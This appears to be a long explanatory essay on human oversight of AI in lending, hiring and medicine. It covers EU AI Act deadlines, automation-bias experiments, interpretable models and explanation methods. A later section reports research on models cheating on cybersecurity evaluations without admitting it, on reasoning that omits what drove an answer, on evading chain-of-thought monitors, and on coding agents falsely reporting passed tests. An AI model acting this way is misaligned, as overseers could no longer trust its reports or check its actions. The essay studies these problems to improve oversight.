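The AI Act makes providers responsible for enabling awareness of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that this doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A vendor could print a clear warning about the bias in its manual, and the bank could still expect forty decisions a day.

None of this is binding yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted that July, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 14 now applies from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a memo by the law firm Paul, Weiss, puts credit scoring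 and recruitment in the first group and medical devices in the second. The loan officer's system would therefore come under the rules eight months before many of the systems that nurses use.

Older systems may stay exempt for much longer. If a vendor first sells a credit model in November 2027, the high-risk rules won't cover it until someone significantly changes its design, and the vendor can keep selling copies of it. Systems intended for public authorities, the ones Green worries about, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

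The same regulation weakened a duty that already applied. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently literate in AI. They now have to take measures to support its development, but under the new text they needn't "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". Lawmakers made the change because of the burden on smaller firms. An overseer who has never studied AI can therefore expect less from this duty, and the bank's separate duty to choose overseers with the right training doesn't apply until December 2027.

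### Testing professionals with a biased adviser

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who played the applicants. As a stand-in for doing a job, each added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a small loan that tripled in value, and chose how much to pay back.

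The researchers trained models to use personal details to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" models left both out and were less accurate, at about 85 per cent compared with 91 or 92 per cent for the generic models.

Then 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. 460 of the professionals had no AI, 474 had a fair model and 477 had a generic one. They earned more if the people they chose performed well. Those with AI saw its grade for each applicant and how much each characteristic had contributed to that grade. The researchers also told them which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

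The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when a model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the model's recommendation.

Even this weak influence changed who lost out. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair model, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. With the generic model, the professionals' choices disadvantaged women and Italians. Their own preferences mattered about equally in all three groups, so the results reflected both human and machine biases.

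This result casts doubt on the second ability in Article 14. The professionals had a plain warning and an explanation for every grade, but neither made them more cautious with the discriminatory model. However, nobody had told them that preventing discrimination was their job, and they were paid for picking good performers, which the generic model predicted better, so they were acting more like managers with targets than like overseers. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override a recommendation. An obvious next experiment would give half the professionals an explicit rule, such as ignoring any points awarded for gender, and pay them for applying it.

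In a summary of the research, the EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports a similar result from the University of Washington. People were shown five candidates, four of them equally qualified, and chose three to interview. Their choices mirrored the racial bias in simulated AI recommendations.

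### What the applicant is entitled to know

An applicant may catch a mistake that the overseer misses. A roofer, for example, knows why he moved house and how much work he has in the spring. European law gives applicants like him some right to an explanation.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with some exceptions. When companies make such decisions, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The restriction on automated decisions looks like the first of Green's three approaches, with the same loophole, since a bank could add a clerk who always agrees with the computer.

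The EU Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023, when it ruled in a case about Schufa, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. So if a lender nearly always follows the score, producing it counts as an automated decision even if an employee signs the letter. *Better together*, an article on human oversight and fairness, cites this case and an earlier one about airline passenger data as the rulings that linked fairness to human intervention.

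In February 2025, the Court ruled in Dun & Bradstreet Austria on what an explanation has to contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have led to a different result. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy has to give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

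So the Court came close to Weld and Bansal's answer, the what-if question. The words "actually applied" also seem to require a faithful explanation. If the bank's letter to the roofer gave his time at his address as the reason, when the model never used it, the bank would have explained a procedure it didn't follow. A regulator might not detect this, because the letter would look sensible.

If a loan officer actually weighs the score against other evidence, the decision may fall outside these GDPR rules. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output even when a person is involved. The person affected can ask the bank what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were, and the bank has to explain, using information from the system's provider.

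It's unclear when anyone can use the right in Article 86. The 2026 regulation postponed Article 14 but not Article 86, which has therefore formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A refused applicant who relied on Article 86 before then would probably have to argue in court that it could already be used.

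These rights do more to help individuals than to reveal patterns. The roofer could show that the bank had misread his income, and he might get his van. But he would not learn that the model treats every seasonal worker the same way, and applicants who never ask for an explanation would gain nothing.

### Green's alternative

Green wants governments to stop relying on human overseers as the main safeguard and proposes institutional oversight instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for the decision at all, and show empirical evidence that any human oversight it proposes will work. The justification would then go to democratic public review, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification was approved.

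The council would have to test the benefits office's caseworkers with the algorithm before buying it. The test would produce the figures of 10, 18 and 14 errors, and somebody at the public meeting would ask why the town should pay for four more mistakes per hundred. If the policy only required a caseworker to check each decision, the council would never need the first figure.

Green's proposal requires an agency to show that oversight works, whereas most of the 41 policies let it assume so until a scandal shows otherwise. The proposal also moves responsibility from the caseworker to the people who chose the system, which makes a moral crumple zone less likely. Shneiderman's independent oversight boards have a similar purpose, but Green's reviewers could reject an algorithm before anyone used it.

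The proposal has its own weaknesses. Public reviewers are human overseers too, and a council committee with thirty items on its agenda could approve an algorithm as automatically as a tired clerk approves a score. Requiring evidence helps only if someone competent reads it. Experiments also go out of date when the vendor updates the model, so the agency would have to repeat them. Green is writing about governments, and a private bank has no electorate, so its regulator would have to take on that role.

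### Oversight in layers

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed reply in defence of human oversight. Its twenty authors include Kaur, Gadiraju and Liao, whose research, discussed in earlier sections, is unfavourable to overseers. The paper accepts much of the criticism, citing Green for the point that oversight may sometimes be humanly impossible and warning that bad design can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

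They define oversight as a deliberate human activity intended to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. By this standard, the loan officer's oversight is effective only if it results in fewer applicants suffering wrong decisions.

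Effective oversight comes in three forms, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person must notice that an output is wrong and decide whether to override it. Synergy requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. At its fullest, synergy also requires complementary performance, in which the person and the system together do better than either would alone.

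Their main example is a tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. It highlights suspicious areas and gives the probability of a haemorrhage. If the tool can't process the image because the patient moved, the radiologist reads the scan without it, which is a handover. If the tool rates a scan as clear and she sees a bleed, she has detected an error. Synergy would mean that she also accepts the tool's warning about a faint bleed she had missed, and ignores its false alarms.

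Gaube and colleagues don't expect her to do everything. They divide oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs. The radiologist corrects the tool's report on the patient she is treating.
- Systemic oversight looks for patterns over days or weeks. A clinical safety officer checks whether the tool's performance is drifting, and a senior radiologist audits diagnoses.
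- Compliance oversight enforces the law and the contract. A compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist that the vendor retrain the model.

Information passes between the layers of oversight. A radiologist who keeps seeing the same error can report it, and a governance committee may then restrict the tool to certain patients, or the clinical lead may suspend it.

A hypothetical example shows why the second layer matters. Twelve radiologists each read 250 scans a month with the tool's help, 3,000 in total. The tool misses 18 bleeds, 12 of them on images from a new scanner that takes a fifth of the scans. An average radiologist sees one or two misses that month, only one of them from the new scanner, so she has no reason to suspect the scanner. The safety officer has all 18 in one list and can see that 12 came from the new scanner, when about four would be expected if it made no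 difference. The officer can see this because the radiologists recorded their corrections, and nobody had to be more vigilant or better at reading explanations.

Gaube and colleagues also list what a person needs to oversee a system. The relevant information has to be available, and she has to notice it and interpret it correctly. She then needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an action that is feasible in the time she has. In practice, this list can help identify a moral crumple zone. The operators at Three Mile Island lacked relevant information because the panel didn't show the valve's position. The loan officer has authority but lacks information about seasonal workers.

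### How much of Green's objection this answers

The layers of oversight answer much of the claim that people can't do the job. A lone operator fails largely because she sees one case at a time, in a hurry, and never finds out what happened next. A safety officer has hundreds of cases and a week to study them. But a single wrong output is still a problem. If the tool misses a bleed tonight, the monthly review comes too late for that patient, and only the radiologist can catch the error in time. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that explanations often fail to help at this point, and that productivity targets can reward people for accepting outputs quickly.

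There is also little evidence yet that the framework reduces harm. The group turned it into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found while filling in the template that two people shared the oversight role without a clear division of labour, so each might leave a problem to the other. This is useful to find before an accident, but it is also a warning that adding layers can spread responsibility until nobody feels it. A better-documented system isn't necessarily safer, and nobody has yet compared harms in hospitals with and without these layers.

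The claim about legitimacy is harder to answer with a framework. Judging oversight by the harm it prevents is the right standard, and a company that applied it honestly could not use an idle overseer as cover. A less scrupulous company could fill in the template, name three layers of staff and carry on as before. Green's proposal deals with this better, because an agency without evidence would not get permission. It helps less once the system is running, when somebody has to notice the new scanner. A government would do well to use Green's test to decide whether to adopt a system, and the framework's layers to monitor it afterwards.

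The layers would be harder for a bank to build than for a hospital, because a bank seldom learns which refusals were mistakes. It could fix this by lending to a small random sample of applicants who fall just below the cut-off and seeing how many repay. It would lose some money on bad loans, but after a few years it would know whether the model was rejecting too many seasonal workers. The bank could run this experiment as part of a systemic layer, whereas an individual loan officer could not.

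This reply helps people outside organisations the least. Gaube and colleagues say that oversight doesn't arise incidentally and that someone has to be assigned and trained to do it. A carer who asks a chatbot about a dose of medicine has no such role or training, and no safety officer collects her corrections. Only the company that runs the chatbot sees enough conversations to notice that it keeps getting the same drug wrong.

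## Whether explanations of complex models can be trusted

An overseer who checks a single output, such as one score or the result for one head scan, needs some account of how the model produced it. If the model is too complex to read, she must rely on a post-hoc explanation. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use a readable model instead.

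### Why a perfect explanation would replace the model

Rudin begins by arguing that an explanation that matched a black box in every case, and for the same reasons, would be a readable version of the model, so a bank using the model could discard the original. Any other explanation is at least partly wrong. An explanatory model that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong about the other 10 per cent. A loan officer who sees forty cases a day would get about four misleading explanations and couldn't tell from her screen which ones they were.

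An explanation can closely match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model works. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that race contributed to them, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that race correlates with age and criminal record, so a fitted model can use race to reproduce a score that ignores it. ProPublica's fitted model therefore couldn't show how COMPAS worked. COMPAS could still be unfair, because a score that ignores race can do more harm to one group than another.

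Explanations can also leave out too much. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most affected a network's answer. Rudin shows two nearly identical maps for one photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Developers who show only the map for the correct label make the method look better than it is.

### Three rules against 130 questions

Rudin's alternative works only if readable models are accurate enough. Her best-known evidence comes from Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, a team she belonged to. They wrote a program called CORELS that searches for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

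share of training cases wrong + λ × number of rules

With the penalty λ set to 0.005, a rule was included only if it corrected at least 0.5 per cent of the training cases. Trying every list of up to ten rules would take about 21 million years. CORELS finishes in about a minute because it skips whole families of lists that it can prove are worse than one it has already found.

The team used records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. The program most often produced this list for predicting whether someone would face a new charge within two years:

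1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three earlier offences, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three earlier offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Such lists were right 66.5 per cent of the time on people outside the training data, compared with 66.0 per cent for COMPAS. This difference is much smaller than the variation between test samples. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff got each one wrong 1 per cent of the time, 73 per cent of forms would contain at least one error.

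Predicting no new charge for everyone would have been right about 54 per cent of the time, which makes the result more modest than it sounds. More complex methods, including random forests, did no better than the rules, but they ran on default settings and used only a small set of yes-or-no facts, which may have limited their performance.

The rules weren't fairer than COMPAS either, since both wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. But anyone can see a likely reason in the rules, because they count youth and past offences, and the Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and have longer records. A defence lawyer can argue about whether past offences should count that much, which is harder to do with a secret formula.

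### Many models that are equally good

The evidence on lending is closer to the loan officer's job. In 2018 FICO, an American credit-scoring company, released data for a competition in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. The organisers assumed that no readable model would be accurate enough. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compares several models on these data, three of which are in the table. The last three columns show the percentage increase in a model's error when the researchers scrambled one fact about the applicants.

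| Model | Accuracy | Outside risk estimate | Recent credit inquiries | Share of credit limit in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees (complex) | 72.3% | 18% | 1% | 3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% | 2% | 2% | 23% |
| Two-layer additive model (readable) | 73.8% | 1% | 8% | 0% |

An eight-layer neural network was 72.2 per cent accurate, and a decision tree with only seven end points was about 72 per cent accurate. Accuracy varied by about two percentage points between test samples, so the two models performed practically the same.

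But the two models rely on different facts. Suppose the bank scores applicants with the additive model and a vendor explains the scores with a logistic regression fitted to the same records. The officer's screen might then list "credit card close to its limit" as a reason, even though scrambling that fact would barely affect the additive model's score.

Statisticians use the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many equally good models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. The argument assumes that most complicated models have a simple counterpart that behaves in nearly the same way.

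*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova and colleagues, 2023) explains why the set of near-best models is often large. Whether the roofer repays the loan depends partly on events that no data set contains, such as a fall from a ladder. Such chance events make a model's record on past loans a poorer guide to how it will do on new ones. A complicated model can fit accidents in the old data and then do badly on new applicants, so analysts move to a simpler type. Within that type, a larger share of the possible models perform about as well as the best, and some of those are likely to be simpler still.

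The same theory shows why it is harder to explain a black box than to replace it. A simple model loses little accuracy when it predicts noisy outcomes, but it usually loses some when it imitates a complicated formula, because the formula contains no noise. Suppose a complex model and a simple one each predict 73 of 100 loans correctly. Both get the same 65 right, and each gets another 8 right that the other gets wrong. The simple model could replace the complex one with no loss of accuracy, but it would be a poor explanation of it because the two disagree about 16 loans.

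Other researchers find that readable models are sometimes less accurate. According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models perform competitively on tabular data, especially small datasets, but fall behind when many variables interact. *XNNTab* (2025) presents a partly neural model that outperformed fully readable ones on nearly all the datasets tested, but tied with logistic regression on one.

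The most accurate models for tabular data are now large pretrained networks, which are opaque. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) changed the last step of such networks so that each prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. The modified networks performed as well as the originals on 55 data sets. A loan officer using one could look up the past loans that counted most towards an applicant's score. That would help her only if a few loans carried most of the weight, and she still couldn't see how the network had judged those loans similar to the applicant's.

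A bank will therefore have to test the trade-off on its own data. It should try several readable methods, because *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 of them on 216 data sets and found none that was consistently best for yes-or-no predictions. Rudin has proposed a law forbidding black boxes in some high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker version would require vendors to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. Vendors have little reason to volunteer this, since it's hard to charge a licence fee for a model made of three short rules.

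### Images, text and general-purpose systems

Rudin's claim that simple models lose little accuracy applies mainly to noisy data with meaningful columns. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, accepts that enormous neural networks dominate vision and language. She says problems in those fields are different because their answers aren't a matter of chance. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so a more complex model can keep getting closer to the right answer.

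Rudin and her colleagues have built image-recognition networks that people can partly understand. Given a photograph of a bird, the network compares parts of it with stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they derive from. The comparisons do produce the answer, but the network learned its own measure of similarity, which users can't inspect.

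Nobody has a rule list that can read a tax return and write an email about a missing page, so the officer's agent will remain a black box. But the bank can use the agent only to collect documents and leave the scoring of the roofer's application to a readable model. The officer would then have to check whether the agent fetched the right figures, which is much easier than working out why a language model gave an application a low score.

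### What an approximate explanation is good for

People who defend post-hoc explanations accept that these explanations are approximate. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, calls the conflict between simplicity and faithfulness an "approximation dilemma". The survey presents this as a problem for designers to solve, but Rudin considers it a reason to avoid them when the stakes are high.

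Rudin's 90 per cent argument is too strong. The Florida rules are wrong about a third of the time but can still be useful to someone who knows that. An approximate explanation can also be useful if its user knows how often it fails and can check it before acting.

A developer looking for faults can test an explanation. Rudin herself describes a network that read X-rays and had picked up on the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of machine. She says that even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed the problem. The developer could then cover the word and run the network again. A loan officer usually has to act on an explanation without any such test, so an error rate that a developer could accept may be too high for her.

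### Why LIME and SHAP can change their reasons

Because LIME works from random copies of a case, it can give different reasons for the same application from one run to the next. Suppose the third and fourth most important reasons for a score are worth 3.0 and 2.8 points, and random sampling typically moves each by half a point. They would swap places in about four runs out of ten, changing the list on a screen that shows only the top three. The vendor can prevent this by using the same random copies every time, but the list could still be wrong. Using more copies reduces the randomness but doesn't help if the simple model is a poor match for the real one.

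A less obvious source of instability in SHAP is that its shares depend on whose scores go into the average. In the earlier example, the average was 60, and SHAP attributed 11 of the roofer's missing points to his irregular income and 8 to his credit card.

Now suppose the vendor compares him only with other self-employed tradespeople, whose average is 50. Most of them also have irregular income, so learning that his is irregular lowers the best guess only to 48. Learning about his card lowers it to 43, and the two facts together still give 41. Income now accounts for 2 points and the card for 7. The main reason for his refusal has changed, even though the model and the roofer are the same. Each answer is correct for its own comparison group, so a screen that doesn't name the group is misleading.

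The reasons can also change when the bank retrains the model. Rudin and colleagues warn that an estimate of how much a variable matters can shift after a single record in the data is swapped. They recommend averaging over many good models and many versions of the data, which gives steadier estimates. These averages help a researcher who wants to know what predicts default in general, but they don't show the roofer how one model handled his application.

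### Reasons that a language model writes itself

Language models can produce fluent explanations of their answers. Many also write out their working, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks more promising than an explanation written afterwards because the model can use the text to reach its answer, but the model can also use information that does not appear in the text.

To test whether a model's stated reasoning reflects how it reached an answer, researchers can change something in the prompt that shouldn't matter. If the answer changes and the reasoning doesn't mention the change, the reasoning is unfaithful. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues reordered the answer options in a prompt's sample questions so that the right one was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their plausible arguments for wrong answers almost never mentioned the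 pattern.

Those models are long out of date, but the method is still useful. In "Reasoning models don't always say what they think" (2025), Anthropic added hints to questions it gave to models that reason at length. When a hint changed the answer, the written reasoning usually didn't mention the hint. A bank could run a similar test by giving its AI agent the same application twice, once with and once without a note that the branch manager has doubts about the applicant.

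More recent tests have used longer tasks. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five leading models, after running each 475 times on cybersecurity tasks. All five sometimes cheated, for instance by looking up answers online, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning (Help Net Security, *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, 2026). When the researchers asked about it afterwards, the models both said what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent whether it followed the rules is a weak check.

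Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend reading a model's written reasoning because it can reveal an intention to misbehave, though they describe the method as imperfect and possibly fragile. It works best when the model has to write down its steps to solve the problem and can't easily control what it writes.

Evidence on the second condition was reassuring. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes a study by OpenAI and several universities that gave 13 models more than 13,000 tasks with instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. The models followed these instructions between 0.1 and 15.4 per cent of the time, depending on the model. The newest model tested, GPT-5.2, is now several generations old.

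AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. According to a Chinese news account, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), recent models can solve much harder problems than their predecessors without writing out the steps. They are also better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they struggle to keep this up over very long stretches of reasoning. The researchers gave explicit instructions in that test, so it doesn't show how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

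Written reasoning therefore gives an overseer better grounds for suspicion than for reassurance. If the agent's reasoning cites the roofer's surname as a reason for doubt, the officer should stop and investigate. If it contains only sensible remarks about cash flow, she has learned much less, because a model swayed by the surname might have written the same thing.

### Whether agents' reports match what they did

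An agent's actions are easier to check than its reasons for them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. An agent may state a plan at the start, and it usually writes a report at the end. In between, the software running the agent logs each action automatically, so the log doesn't depend on the agent's own account.

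A typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. On average, a report referred to about 9 per cent of the actions. A language model given only the report scored 0.20 at reconstructing the kinds of actions taken, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Reports have to be short, since a complete one would be as long as the log, but readers who see so little of the work depend heavily on what the agent chooses to mention.

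The agents dropped about 28 per cent of their planned steps. The researchers measured how far an agent strayed from its plan, and whether its report was closer to the plan or to the log. Suppose the bank's agent plans to fetch the tax records, check the school contract, run the credit model and draft a letter, but skips the contract check. Three of the four planned steps appear in the log in the right order, so the divergence is 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. If its report lists the contract check, credit model and letter, all three items match the plan but only two match the log. The report's tilt towards the plan is the difference between those shares, 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33.

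Across all sessions, the median tilt towards the plan was zero, so reports didn't generally favour the plan. But the further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. The study sorted actions into six broad types, such as reading and writing, so it would miss many differences that matter to a user. It doesn't show that the agents meant to mislead anyone.

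Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to count false claims, using a language model as the judge. The model agreed with a human checker only 56 per cent of the time, so they drew no conclusions from its count. The human checker did find clear examples, including an agent that reported that all tests had passed when it had run none. Another agent claimed to have created a pull request (a proposed change to shared code) that did not appear in the log. These cases show that false reports happen, but not how often. The study covers only coding agents, mostly from one product, and office agents may be better or worse.

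This problem is easier to fix than the one with reasoning. The bank's software could put the matching log entry beside each claim and flag any claim without one. If the agent reported that it had emailed the roofer but the message was still in the drafts folder, the officer would see that at once. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly suggest that the screen flag any reported result that the agent hadn't checked.

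### Looking inside the model

Some researchers hope to avoid relying on a model's explanations of itself by studying its internal quantities. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) does this with one of the large networks for tabular data, and reports interpretable structure inside the network and evidence that it computes in organised steps. XNNTab goes further by building its predictions from internal features that researchers have tried to make readable.

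Loan officers and nurses cannot yet use this work directly. Its results are patterns in thousands of numbers, and experts have to find the patterns, name them and test the names. The names are also approximate. If a researcher labels an internal feature "seasonal income" but the feature also responds to recent divorce, a loan officer who reads the label will be misled in the way Rudin describes.

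The first benefits to non-experts may be indirect. A developer might discover that the credit model infers applicants' ethnicity from other facts, and fix it before any officer sees a score. A company might build an alarm that goes off when an agent's internal activity resembles that of earlier agents caught cheating. The officer wouldn't have to understand the alarm, but the bank would have to find out how often it missed cheating and how often it gave a false alarm.

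## Whether explanations help people catch the system's mistakes

Even a fully accurate explanation of how a model reached its answer helps an overseer only if it changes what she does with that answer. We can use simple arithmetic to work out which changes are worth having.

### What an explanation has to change

Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a borrower will repay. Let a be the share of cases the AI gets right, p the share of its right answers that people accept, and q the share of its wrong answers that they accept. A high q is overreliance. With only two answers, anyone who rejects a wrong one ends up with the right one, so

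team accuracy = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − q)

Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time.

| Screen | p | q | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.95 | 0.80 | 80% |
| An explanation that makes every answer more convincing | 0.98 | 0.92 | 80% |
| An explanation that exposes mistakes | 0.95 | 0.40 | 88% |

In the first row, the team is no more accurate than the AI alone. The second explanation leaves the team's accuracy unchanged, although people now accept nearly all of the AI's mistakes. Right answers are four times as common as wrong ones here, so a 3-point rise in p cancels a 12-point rise in q. If q had risen by only 6 points, the team's accuracy would have gone up, and a researcher might have reported that the explanation helped, even though people caught fewer mistakes than before.

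### Beer, books and law school questions

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that in much of the earlier research, explanations seemed to help people, but the AI alone was more accurate than people using it. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51 per cent of the time, people with the AI and its explanations 75 per cent, and the AI alone 87 per cent.

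The group, which included Weld, therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Crowdworkers judged whether 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews were positive, or answered 20 questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was right 84 per cent of the time on the reviews and 65 per cent of the time on the test questions. The researchers recruited 1,626 people and ended up with about 100 in each condition. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanations were highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the test questions. Participants earned more for correct answers and learned after each question whether they had been right.

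On all three tasks, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, people alone scored 82 per cent, those who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89, and those who also saw an explanation of the answer scored 88. No explanation on any task significantly improved on showing just the answer and confidence. On beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

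The book reviews were an exception. With the explanation, people did about 5 per cent better on the reviews the AI got wrong, perhaps because most of the AI's mistakes were obvious to anyone who read the review.

Bansal and colleagues had a researcher pick out the most convincing phrases by hand, but this made no significant difference, so clumsy explanations weren't the main problem. They also tried showing the case for the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, as intended, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly.

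### The average across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone, but 0.64 better than people alone. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), an automated update by the same team, covers newer systems and finds a slightly larger loss (0.35) and a smaller gain (0.53).

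Which comparison matters depends on what an employer can choose. A bank that can let its model decide alone should ask whether adding an officer improves on the model. A hospital that must have a doctor make the diagnosis should ask whether the AI improves on the doctor, and on average it does. Neither average is a good guide to a particular workplace, because in *AutoAnalysis* about 94 per cent of the variation in the comparison with the model alone reflects real differences between experiments rather than chance.

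Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, a commentary on the 2024 paper, highlights the paper's finding that explanations and confidence scores made no significant difference to performance. That average result could mean that explanations never matter, or that a few kinds help while the rest have no effect or do harm.

### Checking the answer instead of the reasoning

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the system's answer.

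Their main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way out, a person must either believe it or solve the maze herself. If it draws the path, she can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems like this, which are slow to solve but quick to check. One is colouring a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match. Finding a colouring may mean trying an enormous number of combinations, but checking one only requires looking at each border once. The finished colouring is called a certificate, and a useful explanation likewise lets a person check an answer without having to solve the problem herself.

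Most explanations studied in the research don't help people catch the system's mistakes. For example, an AI might wrongly class a film review as positive and highlight the reviewer's praise for the special effects. A person who checks the highlighted words finds real praise, and has to read the rest of the review to learn that the reviewer hated the film. The same kind of highlighting works well for a question about where Einstein was born, because one highlighted sentence from a reliable encyclopedia is enough to check the answer.

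Fok and Weld list 29 experiments. In 21 of them, the explanation didn't allow verification and the human-AI team failed to beat its better member. In five, the explanation did allow verification and the team succeeded. In the remaining three, which include two of Bansal's tasks, the team succeeded without verification, but it also succeeded when people saw no explanation. The pattern has no exceptions, which is impressive. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. The evidence would be stronger if somebody sorted a new set of explanations before running the experiments.

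If checking is easy enough, even a poor AI can help. Fok and Weld imagine a person who labels images correctly 80 per cent of the time, choosing from 1,000 labels, with an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. If she can always tell when it is right, she accepts those answers and does the other 90 per cent herself, which gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82 per cent. (With many possible answers, rejecting a wrong one doesn't give her the right one, so her own accuracy enters the formula.)

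This is a substantial change from Weld's view in 2018, when he and Bansal wanted people to understand the model well enough to predict its behaviour. Five years later, he and Fok thought that faithfulness was largely irrelevant to a single decision. If a document proves the AI's answer, the person deciding needn't know how the AI found it, even if the method was strange. They set aside debugging and auditing, where they accept that explanations of the model's reasoning may be useful. Rudin's objection to unfaithful explanations therefore still applies to the bank's developer, who has to fix the model.

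The theory is discouraging for the loan officer, because nobody can verify a forecast when it is made. Fok and Weld describe two loan applicants with identical data. The AI predicts that both will repay, but one defaults. Under the usual definition, relying on the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, though nobody could have told the two apart. Fok and Weld would instead call reliance appropriate whenever the AI is more likely than the person to be right. This is a fairer way to judge the officer, but it requires her to know how accurate she and the model are on similar cases, which she can seldom find out.

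She can still check some of the information the score is based on. If the screen showed the roofer's recorded income beside the bank statement it came from, she could catch a misread figure in seconds.

### What checking costs

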